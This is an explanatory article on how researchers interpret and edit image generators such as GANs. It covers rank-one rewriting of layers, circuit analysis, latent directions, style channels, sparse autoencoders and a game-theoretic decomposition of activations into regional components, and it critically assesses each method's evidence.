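In one edit, Bau and colleagues made a StyleGAN2 church generator draw trees in place of domes. The user copies a tree from one generated image and pastes it over a dome in another. The copied tree supplies v\*, and the place it covers supplies k\*. The user also marks a few similar places in other images, from which the tool calculates d. The tool then applies the rule change in about eight seconds. This edit changed one direction in the seventh layer, and the generator then drew trees growing out of church towers in new images too.

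The researchers tested the edit, and a second one that turned domes into pointed spires, on 10,000 images. They used a segmentation network to count how many dome pixels had changed to the intended class. They measured unwanted changes in the rest of the picture with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look, with 0 meaning no change.

| Method | Domes to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees | Change elsewhere |
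|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted change to one layer | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Unrestricted change to one layer | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Change to all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The restricted method was more effective than both alternatives and did far less damage elsewhere in the picture. This is good evidence that the chosen directions correspond to something specific in how the generator draws domes. The spire edit used ten directions instead of one, so the two percentages don't compare the same kind of change. About half of the dome pixels still did not become trees. The segmentation network may have mislabelled some of these, since its training images are unlikely to have included a tree on a tower. A looser version of the search converted 59.4 per cent but changed the rest of the picture more, with an LPIPS of 0.13.

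The edits also had flaws. Crowdworkers found the original churches more realistic than those with new spires in 63.8 per cent of comparisons. An edit that added open-mouthed smiles to a face generator raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4 to 84.4 per cent. Another removed most glasses from faces but left some side pieces and the distortion from the lenses.

Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting directly with ablation. Their church generator sometimes drew watermarks like those on stock photographs. They marked the text in ten images, ranked the units by how strongly they responded to it, and counted the watermarks left in 1,000 images:

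| Intervention | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units ablated | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units ablated | 0 | 4 |
| One direction changed | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also distorted the churches, whereas the rank-one edit left them mostly intact. The rank-one edit depended on ablation, since its target was an image that ablating 30 units had repaired. But it removed watermarks that ablating those 30 units had left behind.

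### Reversing a reflection

The edit closest to the door problem changed how one part of a picture depends on another. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also makes reflections appear on shiny tables. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows, and marked where the reflected light differed. They searched for a rank-one change that would make these places dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. They tried every layer, and layer 6 gave the best fit. After the edit, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. The paper shows example pictures but gives no success rate.

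A change in one direction of one layer is therefore enough to reverse a relationship between distant objects, but the experiment doesn't establish that the original rule was stored there. Suppose a window adds 0.5 to the brightness of a table. An edit could replace this contribution with −0.5, or leave it in place and add −1 by another route. Both make the table equally dim, but only the first changes the original mechanism. The edit may also act at the table's position, or at the window, with later layers carrying the effect to the table.

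The dome edits have the same limit. A successful edit shows that a certain change to the weights is sufficient for a new rule, but not how the unedited generator drew a dome or which later units responded. None of the edits that Bau and colleagues report adds a door to the sky.

Describing a layer as a memory assumes that each position acts mostly independently of its neighbours. To test this, the researchers generated images from patches of a layer in isolation and compared them with the same patches cut from full images. They concluded that the assumption suits layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers from 4 onwards in Progressive GAN, where an isolated patch usually shows the same object as in the full image. If this also holds for the church generator in *GAN Dissection*, much of what prevents a door from appearing in the sky may be in the other 492 units at that position, and less in the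 surroundings. But the reflections show that distant positions can matter too.

Others have mostly used rewriting as an editing tool. *CreativeGAN* (2021) uses it to steer a GAN towards novel designs, and *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies it to image classifiers. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same rank-one formula to correct networks that make predictions.

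### From one layer to a circuit

Circuit analysis tries to trace the steps that rewriting leaves out. It treats a network as a graph whose nodes are features or components and whose edges are the connections between them. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a circuit is the part of this graph responsible for a specific behaviour.

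The review's example is a circuit of two attention heads in language models. Suppose a text contains the name "Mr Dursley", which the model processes in pieces, including "D" and "urs". The first head records at "urs" that the preceding piece was "D". When "Mr D" appears again later, the second head uses this record to raise the probability that "urs" comes next. Explaining how the model arrives at this prediction requires describing both heads and the connection between them.

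*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it and a measure of its strength. Then they use activation patching, which gives a component the value it had for a different input, to see which components affect the measure. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections. Their algorithm selected 68 of the 32,000 connections they counted in GPT-2-small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This shows that the algorithm selects relevant connections, but not that it finds all of them.

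Treating each unit in a GAN as a node increases the number of connections to search. There are 262,144 connections between layers 4 and 5 alone, because each of the 512 units in one layer connects to all 512 in the other. Each connection may also matter at some positions and not at others.

### How far circuits have reached image generators

Circuit analysis has also been used outside language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it back to a series of studies that began with visualising features in neural networks. More recently, *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that researchers have automated the search for circuits in networks that recognise visual concepts. Barez and colleagues still list extending these methods beyond transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as an open problem. That includes the generators in *GAN Dissection*,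 which are not transformers.

There appears to be no circuit study of a GAN. *Neurally-Guided Structure Inference* (2019) comes closest to a layer-by-layer account, tracking how the statistical structure of the values changes across the layers of a small GAN. That GAN generated random vectors instead of images, and the study did not identify units or connections that carry out a function.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports circuits for edges, textures and meaning in another kind of image generator, a diffusion model with 262 million parameters, about a tenth the size of Stable Diffusion XL. According to the paper, larger models may spread their circuits over a larger number of redundant components, and the mechanisms need more detailed causal tests.

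The other close case is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an input into a few latent numbers, and its decoder network reconstructs the input from them, so the decoder works much like a GAN's generator. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, looked for circuits in 75 trained VAEs. Most were trained on tables of data, and 15 on dSprites, a collection of simple black and white shapes that vary in five factors, such as size and position.

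They define a circuit as a set of latent numbers and the encoder pathways leading to them. They changed the decoder's input and measured the effect on its output, but traced activity between layers only in the encoder. So even this study does not show how signals pass between the decoder layers that draw an image.

Roy and colleagues measured how far each latent number specialises in one factor. The score is 1 if every latent number responds to a single factor and 0 if each responds equally to all of them. A latent number that responded equally to two of the five factors would score 0.57. The average for dSprites was 0.125, so the circuits overlapped heavily even though the factors in those pictures vary independently by design.

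They also tried to find which encoder layer carries the effect of a change in the input. They changed part of the input, held one layer at its original values, and measured how much of the effect still reached the latent numbers. Almost none did, whichever layer they held fixed, because the encoder's layers form a single chain and fixing any one of them blocks everything that comes before it.

Progressive GAN's generator is a single chain of layers. Holding all of layer 8 at its values from before the door was added would remove the door from a wall, as would doing the same at layer 10. Neither result would show where or how a door signal fades in the sky, so the experiment has to work with parts smaller than a whole layer.

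Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six types of VAE on five image datasets and measured whether different interventions changed different units. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, this separation was strongest in the layer of latent numbers, reaching 0.80 on a scale where 1 means uncorrelated changes. They found little separation in decoder layers, possibly because changes in an object's shape and position both need the same units for edges. If GAN generators are similar, a circuit for doors would share many of its units with circuits for windows and walls. Explaining the circuit would then require knowing how its units are connected and when each has an effect, as well as which units it contains.

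An experimenter could start with two pictures, inserting the same door values on a wall in one and in the sky in the other. At a later layer, they could copy a few units' values from the wall position to the sky position and see whether a door appears. Repeating this for different units and layers would show where the two signals diverge and which units make the difference. The experimenter could then test the connections leading into those units. If a door appeared only after nearly every unit at the position was copied, the experimenter would learn little, because that would be copying a piece of the building into the sky.

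## Is a single unit the right piece to study?

Changing one direction, a weighted combination of units, removed watermarks that ablating 60 separate units had not. Perhaps a generator's concepts correspond more closely to directions, or to groups of units, than to single units.

### A concept on the diagonal

Suppose two units, a and b, jointly encode how much tree (t) and how much brick (s) belongs at some position:

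a = t + s, b = t − s

Later layers can recover both amounts, since t = (a + b)/2 and s = (a − b)/2. For example, if a is 3 and b is 1, then t is 2 and s is 1. On a graph of a against b, trees lie along one diagonal and bricks along the other.

| Intervention | a | b | Tree | Brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| b set to zero | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
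| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 subtracted from each | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either unit removes only part of the tree and also changes the brick. Ablating both units removes the brick along with the tree. Removing the tree alone requires moving along the tree diagonal.

Unit a is polysemantic, meaning it is active for several unrelated concepts. The living-room unit that marked both sofas and ceilings may be another example. The LessWrong forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can be polysemantic even when, as here, the concepts' directions are at right angles and don't interfere with each other.

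Superposition is the stronger claim that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Three concepts can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes these false readings. When two are present, both with strength 1, measuring along either one's direction gives only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

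Neither possibility means that units are arbitrary, since randomly rotated ones matched far fewer concepts, but many concepts could still lie between the axes.

### Directions of greatest variation

Some researchers looked for better pieces to study in the latent vector instead of the layers. A direction in latent space is a fixed pattern of changes to the vector's numbers, and moving along it changes units throughout the generator.

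Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a cloud of points and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For StyleGAN, the points were a million random latent vectors after conversion to w. With the directions as the columns of a table V, an edit is

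w′ = w + Vx

where x says how far to move along each one. BigGAN has no w, so the researchers applied PCA to the output of an early layer and used regression to find the matching changes in z.

In StyleGAN2's face generator, the first 100 of 512 components accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. Adjusting the first few changed large features such as head rotation and apparent gender. In a cat generator, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions instead kept almost nothing constant.

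Many components still mixed several attributes. The second component for faces turned the head and changed the apparent gender. When Härkönen and colleagues applied it only to the first three layers, the head turned with less change to anything else. Other components controlled hair colour or lighting when restricted to suitable layers. A useful control therefore consisted of a direction and a range of layers, and a person had to find it by trying sliders and then name it. The paper shows many examples but doesn't report what share of components had a clear meaning.

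PCA also looks for the directions of greatest variation, which may not be meaningful. In the tree and brick example, it finds the two diagonals only if the amounts of tree and brick vary independently and to different degrees. If they vary equally, the cloud is round and PCA can't distinguish the diagonals from any other pair of perpendicular axes. PCA's directions must be at right angles, but meaningful ones need not be, as *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) notes.

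### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, observed that a random direction usually changes several things at once, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from that of another random direction. So they trained a set of K directions to have effects that are easy to tell apart.

Each training step picks a latent vector z, a direction a_k and a distance ε between −6 and 6. The generator, which stays fixed, makes one image from z and another from z + εa_k. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both images and guesses which direction and distance separate them. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor together to minimise

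E[cross-entropy(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|]

where k̂ and ε̂ are the guesses. If two directions both zoom in, the reconstructor confuses them and the first term pushes them apart. The second term discourages directions that turn every picture into the same one, because the distance would then be impossible to guess.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at what each direction did to ten images. A direction counted as interpretable if it acted consistently and changed one easily understood thing. For comparison, they also judged random directions and single coordinates of z:

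| Share judged interpretable | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Single coordinates | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Learned directions | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

The method clearly helped with the digits and anime faces. On Progressive GAN it did no better than random directions, and on BigGAN it barely beat single coordinates. BigGAN's learned directions were more varied than its coordinates, though. Nearly half of the interpretable directions changed the picture's geometry, while 83 per cent of the interpretable coordinates changed colour or texture.

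The reconstructor identified the learned directions for anime faces with 99 per cent accuracy, but people could interpret only about a quarter of them, so a network may be able to tell apart effects that mean nothing to a person.

Moving BigGAN's latent vector in one direction turned the background white and left the main object in place. Voynov and Babenko used this to label the background in generated images automatically, then trained a segmentation network on those labels. On real photographs, the network's average error was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction must have worked on a wide range of images for the labels to be that useful. But the result doesn't show which units separate an object from its background, because the researchers changed the latent vector rather than individual units.

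### Groups of units

*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* keeps to units but groups them. The method begins with hybrid images that exchange only one channel c, and averages the size of the change at each pixel:

influence(c) = E|hybrid image − original image|

The researchers mapped where each channel affects the picture, smoothed each map, and kept the top quarter of its pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to express all the maps as combinations of a few templates, and grouped the channels by which template contributed most to each map.

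For a VAE trained on faces, three groups of channels corresponded to the background, face and hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of channels, over 90 per cent of the shared channels fell into the same group. Consistency dropped considerably with four groups. In a simple GAN, one of the three groups combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, so groups can be useful without matching a concept.

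They then used groups to transfer features in BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper faces. Exchanging one group transferred the hair from one face to another, and exchanging each of the other two changed different facial features. The FID between these hybrids and real photographs was only 2 to 16 per cent higher than for BEGAN's ordinary output. However, they had to exchange a group's channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, so the right piece to study may span layers as well as units.

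The paper defines a group of channels as modular if its values from any image can be combined with the remaining channels' values from any other image to give a state that the generator can reach. Groups in an ordinary GAN are unlikely to meet this definition strictly, because all channels depend on the same latent vector. If a group's values determine that vector, they also determine the values of the remaining channels. Exchanging groups still gave good FIDs, so it can work well without strict modularity.

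Grouping by location also suits centred portraits. Trees can appear almost anywhere in church pictures, so averaging over images would blur a tree channel's map. The researchers made convincing hybrids with BigGAN, including a teddy bear in a koala's tree, but they measured how stable the groups were only on faces.

### The case for single units

The strongest evidence that single units can be meaningful comes from StyleGAN2, where w sets one scale for each unit. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) called these scales style channels. Changing one is close to strengthening or weakening a single unit across the whole image. The largest model had 6,048 of them, plus 3,040 that affect only the conversion to colours.

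To find channels with a local effect, the researchers calculated how much each of 32 by 32 regions of the image would change if a channel changed slightly. They kept the most sensitive regions, as many as a given part of the face covers, and compared them with that part:

overlap = |sensitive regions ∩ part| / |part|²

Dividing by the square of the area makes large and small parts comparable. If the sensitive regions were scattered at random, their expected overlap would be 1/1024 for both the hair and the mouth. A channel counted as local if the same part had the highest overlap in most of 1,000 images and no other part did so more than half as often.

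| Generator | Style channels tested | Local channels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

Some channels controlled very specific details, with separate channels for whether an ear was visible, its shape, and whether it had an earring. For each part of the face, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten of the ten most local channels controlled something meaningful.

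They also searched for channels that control a named attribute. They took 1,000 images with, say, grey hair, and expressed each channel's value as its distance from the overall average in standard deviations. The score is the average distance divided by its spread across the 1,000 images:

θ = |μ_e| / σ_e

A channel that averages about 2 standard deviations above the mean scores 4 if its spread is 0.5, but only 1 if its spread is 2. The researchers tried the 30 highest-scoring channels for each of 26 attributes and found at least one single-channel control for 16 of them, including grey hair, smiling and lipstick. Their notes describe the earring control as entangled with gender, so 16 may be a slight overcount, but the search for local channels also found controls for arched and bushy eyebrows, which this search had missed.

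Whether a single unit is the right piece to study depends partly on the concept. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own channels, but some attributes, including youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones, had no single channel that controlled them. Youth is a combination of visible features, so making a face look younger meant changing several channels at once.

### Scoring the separation

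Wu and colleagues measured how well the numbers in z, w and the style channels correspond to attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, used classifiers to score 31 attributes, and trained models to predict each attribute from the numbers. They used three measures: disentanglement, which is high if each number helps predict at most one attribute; completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on at most one number; and informativeness, which is the accuracy of the predictions.

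| Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Since w determines every style channel, the channels contain no information about the image that w lacks. The higher scores show that the information is better separated. But the scores measure prediction, and a channel can predict an attribute without causing it.

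A second measure, Attribute Dependency, gauges how much editing one attribute changes others. The researchers changed one attribute by a set amount, according to its classifier, then averaged the changes in the classifier outputs for other attributes, each relative to its usual variation. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single style channels disturbed other attributes less than directions from *GANSpace* or InterFaceGAN, a method that learns directions from labelled examples. This is good evidence that single channels can be more precise than directions. But the comparison covers only three attributes, all of which have a single-channel control, so it can't show which approach would be better for "young" or "chubby".

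StyleGAN2's design may also favour single units, because it gives each unit its own scale throughout training. Progressive GAN doesn't, and researchers studying what causes it to draw trees and chairs needed sets of units. Even in StyleGAN2, changing one style channel alone usually creates a combination that no w would produce. The edits in the paper look realistic, but when the researchers fitted all the style channels freely to a real photograph, later edits had more artifacts than when they fitted w.

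### Learning a dictionary of pieces

Since about 2023, many researchers have looked for pieces with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly in language models. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's values x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The encoder, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, calculates the strength of each entry:

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

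ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then reconstructs the layer as x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec, where each column of W_dec is one direction. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the strengths, rewards using few entries. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units, so in principle an SAE could separate three concepts that share two units.

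*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to image patches in vision transformers. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They improved its performance on three tasks, including resistance to misleading words written in a picture, by suppressing selected features. This worked best in the middle layers.

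Researchers have since applied SAEs to image generators. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes experiments that steer Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and *LouvreSAE* (2025) uses an SAE to represent and transfer artistic style. No one appears to have published an SAE trained on the units of a GAN. Training one on Progressive GAN would be simple, since each of the 64 positions in layer 4 supplies a list of 512 values. Researchers could then test whether removing a "chair" entry eliminates more chairs, with less damage to the room, than ablating 20 units does.

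### Are the dictionary's entries the true pieces?

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right entries. If two concepts always occur together, reconstruction alone can't separate them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The sparsity term can even favour merging concepts that often, but not always, occur together. Suppose "red" and "door" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing a red door with both entries gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "red door" entry of length 1 along the diagonal gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) mentions several projects on whether SAEs learn such composed features or miss expected ones.

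A second training run also might not find the same dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the problem to the rule that strengths can't be negative. If one direction encodes both brighter and darker, the SAE needs two opposite entries for it, and such pairs make it harder to guarantee a unique solution. An entry that appears in only one run may still be a useful control, but it is a poor candidate for a basic component of the network.

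Recent results on language models have also revived the case for units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in the models' MLP layers give as sparse a description as SAE features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds features from groups of neurons that are active together, using a method related to the factorisation used to group GAN channels. These features steered three language models better than SAE features did. These results don't settle the matter for GANs, but they make it harder to assume that a learned dictionary must be better than the units it replaces.

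### Controls that don't combine

Finding better pieces would not by itself explain how they combine to make an image. An SAE may split a layer's values into a sum of dictionary entries, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the image isn't the sum of what each entry would produce alone. Claflin suggests in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks encode how features combine separately from the features themselves. This proposal comes from one independent researcher and would need testing on image generators.

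Wu and colleagues show pairs of style channels that act independently even when both affect the same part of a picture, such as the hair. This is encouraging, but the 1,871 local channels for faces form about 1.7 million pairs, and the paper illustrates only a few.

Some controls depend on each other. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's. Lipstick and makeup directions changed women's faces but had little or no effect on men's. The directions for masculinity and age could be combined freely, except that the generator did not produce a masculine child. The researchers could name both directions and move along them, but knowing the directions does not explain how the generator prevents this combination.

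## Can every part of a generated image be accounted for?

Even a precise control explains only one feature of a picture. Wu and colleagues could add an earring through a single style channel, but the generator also has to draw the skin, hair, light and background, and make them fit together. In *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that methods such as *GAN Dissection* give detailed insight into units but often miss how the whole network organises information. They defined the conditions a full account would have to meet, then tried to produce one. Their paper, revised in 2025, makes the most explicit case that studying single units leaves image generation partly unexplained.

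### Three requirements

Chen and colleagues start from the block of numbers r that one layer outputs for a given picture. They want to write it as a baseline plus several feature components, each a vector as large as r itself:

r = r₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m

The baseline r₀ is the average of r over many latent vectors. Each component c_k comes with a set of patches A_k, the parts of the picture it should draw. The decomposition has to meet three requirements:

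| Requirement | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The baseline and the components sum to the layer's whole activation | Some of the layer's activity belongs to no component |
| Boundedness | Adding c_k changes only the patches in A_k | A component for a tree also darkens a distant wall |
| Consistency | Adding c_k adds the same pattern p_k, whatever the other components do | A component draws a door on a wall but nothing in the sky |

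If all three hold, the picture is a sum as well:

x = x₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m

where x₀ is the picture that the later layers draw from the baseline. To account for a patch, one would only need to list the components whose sets include it. This asks a lot of the network, because its later layers are nonlinear.

### Verdicts on earlier methods

Chen and colleagues judge that *GAN Dissection* meets completeness but fails boundedness and consistency. They say it does not guarantee that the units it finds for an object control only that object's region (boundedness) or have the same effect regardless of the other units' activations (consistency). The door experiment supports their judgment on consistency, but there is less evidence for their judgment on boundedness, because ablating tree units left other objects unchanged, at least by pixel count.

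In their assessment, *GANSpace* fails completeness because its directions control only some of an image's attributes, and it fails boundedness because those directions alter the image's overall structure. They apply the same standards to more recent editing methods. GradCtrl, which finds curved paths through a GAN's latent space, fails completeness because its edits are limited to concepts people defined. Asyrp, which edits images inside a diffusion model, fails boundedness.

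The two verdicts on completeness are hard to reconcile. If every unit counts, with or without a label, *GAN Dissection* is complete, because the 512 units of a layer make up its whole activation. But *GANSpace* is then complete too, because the full set of directions it finds in w, added to the average, makes up the whole of w. If only pieces with a known meaning count, both methods fail, since many units and directions have none. Completeness is therefore a poor measure of how much a method explains, and is demanding only when combined with the other two requirements.

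### Finding the components

The method first measures how much of r a given part of the picture needs. Chen and colleagues divide the picture into a 6 by 6 grid and choose a set S of patches. They then search for the minimal feature m(S), the smallest activation from which the later layers can still draw those patches. Every candidate has the form

r₀ + α·(r − r₀)

with a separate weight α between 0 and 1 for each number in the block. A weight of 0 gives the number its average value, and a weight of 1 gives it the value it has for this picture. Gradient descent looks for the weights that minimise

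‖m(S)‖₁ + (λ/|S|) · error(S)

The first term is the sum of the absolute values in the activation. The second is the difference between the patches drawn and the same patches in the original picture, divided by the number of patches and multiplied by λ. Errors outside S don't count, so the rest of the picture may differ from the original.

Minimal features overlap, because some of what one patch needs may serve another patch too. To separate the shared part from the rest, the researchers adapted a formula from cooperative game theory, the Harsanyi interaction. In earlier work on classifiers, it measured AND relationships, meaning effects that occur only when every patch in a set is visible, such as the head and body of a bird. The new version describes an OR relationship, in which the network needs a component as soon as it has to draw any patch in the component's set. If N contains all the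 patches under study, the component for a set A is

c(A) = −Σ (−1)^(|A|−|L|) · m(N∖L), summed over every subset L of A

where N∖L means N without the patches in L, and the vertical bars count patches.

Suppose there are only two patches, each feature is a single number and the baseline is 0. Patch one needs a minimal feature of 3, patch two needs 4, and both together need 5. The components are then

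c(1) = m(1,2) − m(2) = 5 − 4 = 1

c(2) = m(1,2) − m(1) = 5 − 3 = 2

c(1,2) = m(1) + m(2) − m(1,2) = 3 + 4 − 5 = 2

The arithmetic is the same as for two overlapping circles with areas of 3 and 4. Together they cover an area of 5, so they must overlap by 2. The three components sum to 5. For patch one, c(1) and c(1,2) add up to 3, and for patch two, c(2) and c(1,2) add up to 4.

### Tests on four generators

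The first version of the paper tested only BigGAN. The revision adds StyleGAN2, a variational autoencoder called NVAE, and SiD, a diffusion model that makes an image in one step. For each picture, Chen and colleagues studied nine of the 36 patches, which they chose at random from the main object. Nine patches form 2⁹ or 512 different sets, counting the empty one, and the paper accordingly speaks of 512 components. (It is a coincidence that many Progressive GAN layers have 512 units.)

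To test boundedness, they added a component and looked at how the image changed. For every component they display, more than 97.9 per cent of the pattern's strength lay inside its own patches. They also picked one patch and added all the components whose sets did not include it, and the patch barely changed. This result is informative because the formula doesn't guarantee it. In the two-patch example, the formula fixes c(2) at 2, but the later layers determine whether an activation of 2 leaves patch one unchanged.

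Some of this boundedness probably comes from the convolutional architecture, since each position in a GAN's feature maps affects a specific patch of the image, as *PandA* (2022) points out. A researcher could therefore get fairly bounded pieces without game theory by keeping the layer's actual values at the positions under one patch and using the average everywhere else. Comparing the original pieces with these would show how much the search for minimal features adds.

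Chen and colleagues next asked how well a few components could reproduce the minimal features. They kept the 30 strongest of the 512 and reported an error of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. However, they calculated this by comparing the average error per number with the norm of the whole vector, which makes errors look small. For example, a block of 10,000 numbers that all equal 1 has a norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) of 100. If every number were wrong by 0.4, or 40 per cent, this measure would give an error of 0.4 per cent. The reported figures could therefore reflect either a close match or a poor one.

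They also tested whether components carry over to cases other than the one they came from, and reported rates of 88.0 and 76.3 per cent, neither of which comes from a GAN.

In a further experiment, the researchers divided pictures into nine patches and rebuilt them one patch at a time, adding all the components that each new patch needed. The object appeared piece by piece, but the background did not. Patches they had not yet reached also appeared in part, which they explain by components that serve several patches. This explanation fits their theory, but it makes the theory hard to disprove with this experiment, because a shared component could explain almost any change in another patch.

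### Sums that always come out right

The sums in the two-patch example would work with any numbers. If both patches together needed 10 instead of 5, the formula would give components of 6, 7 and −3, which sum to 10 and still give back 3 and 4. The components would add up even if the generator's later layers combined them unpredictably. Chen and colleagues prove that a decomposition with all three properties would have an OR structure, and that the components from their formula have the right sums. They don't prove that these components are bounded or consistent, so the case for those two properties depends on the experiments.

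The paper also presents seven axioms that the Harsanyi interaction satisfies as further evidence that the method is trustworthy. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that researchers often justify attribution methods by the axioms behind the Shapley value, even though it remains ambiguous what the resulting numbers mean as measures of importance. This general criticism isn't a reply to Chen and colleagues, but it applies to their argument because the axioms describe the formula and hold for any network.

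The test for sparsity, on the other hand, could have failed. Most of the numbers in the components were almost zero, but when the researchers replaced StyleGAN's activation with a block of random numbers and ran the same procedure, the components were dense. The procedure therefore doesn't make everything look sparse, and the trained network's activation has some structure that noise lacks. But this is a single example, and the activation behind a badly distorted picture would have been a harder comparison than noise.

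### Nine patches out of 36

The proof of completeness assumes that m(N), the minimal feature for all the patches under study, equals r, but this may not hold in the experiments. When N contains nine patches, m(N) is the smallest activation that draws those nine, so it can leave out anything that serves only the other 27. The components add up only to m(N), so any remainder of r belongs to no component, which violates completeness. The missing background in the patch-by-patch experiment is consistent with this.

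Even including every patch might leave something unaccounted for. If either of two units could draw a door alone, the search for the smallest sufficient activation could keep one and leave the other out of every component. In StyleGAN2, w also sets the scale of the feature maps in later layers, so even a complete account of r would omit part of what determines the image.

The restriction to nine patches comes from the computing time required. A grid of 36 patches has 2³⁶ possible sets of patches, about 69 billion. Chen and colleagues needed roughly 30 minutes on four graphics cards to compute 512 minimal features, and at that rate 36 patches would take about 7,700 years. They list long computing time and limited precision as limitations. A 3 by 3 grid would cover the whole picture in the same time as the current nine patches, but each patch would be four times as large and would often contain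 several objects.

### Places instead of meanings

Each component is labelled only with a list of patches. If c(1,2) serves two patches on a dog's back, it could carry the colour of the coat, the direction of the light or an edge that runs through both. To find out, someone would have to look at the pattern it adds, much as people looked at the images that activated a unit. The grid also cuts across objects, so one patch may contain half an ear and some grass. Chen and colleagues plan to replace the grid with patches that follow the picture's contents.

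The method also computes components separately for each picture. Unlike the label "window unit", which describes part of the generator, a component for patches 4 and 7 of one kitchen describes only that kitchen, unless someone shows that the same component recurs in others.

*PandA* factorises the feature maps of many generated images into parts and appearances. Parts are regions of the maps that correspond to something meaningful, and appearances are patterns across the units. A user can then choose where to edit separately from what to change. The method is meant for local editing, so it doesn't have to account for everything in the layer, but we learn more about the generator from its parts and appearances than from a list of patches.

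### Consistency and context

Consistency requires that components don't interact. But a generator might draw a door only where a door signal a and a building signal b are both present, so that the door's area is a × b. If each signal is a separate component, adding a draws a whole door when b is present and nothing when b is absent, which violates consistency.

Merging the two signals into one component solves the problem, because the merged component always draws the door. The search for minimal features tends to merge them anyway, since the smallest activation that draws the door has to include both. But merging hides the door's dependence on a building, which an explanation of why no door appears in the sky would have to describe. In the extreme case, a single component equal to r − r₀, with the whole picture as its set, meets all three requirements but explains nothing. A useful decomposition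 must also have small, sparse pieces.

Several findings suggest that context matters in real generators. One example besides the doors is the StyleGAN2 direction that adds wrinkles to adults but not to children. In such cases, units or directions whose effects vary may describe the generator accurately. The inconsistency that Chen and colleagues count against *GAN Dissection* would then be a property of the network, and a method could avoid it only by merging the interacting parts.

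The tests also rely on activations that the generator may never produce. A picture made from the baseline and a few components combines actual values for some of the layer's activations with averages for the rest. The 2024 version acknowledges that no theory guarantees these mixtures stay within the range of activations that latent vectors can produce. Zeroing a unit has the same problem.

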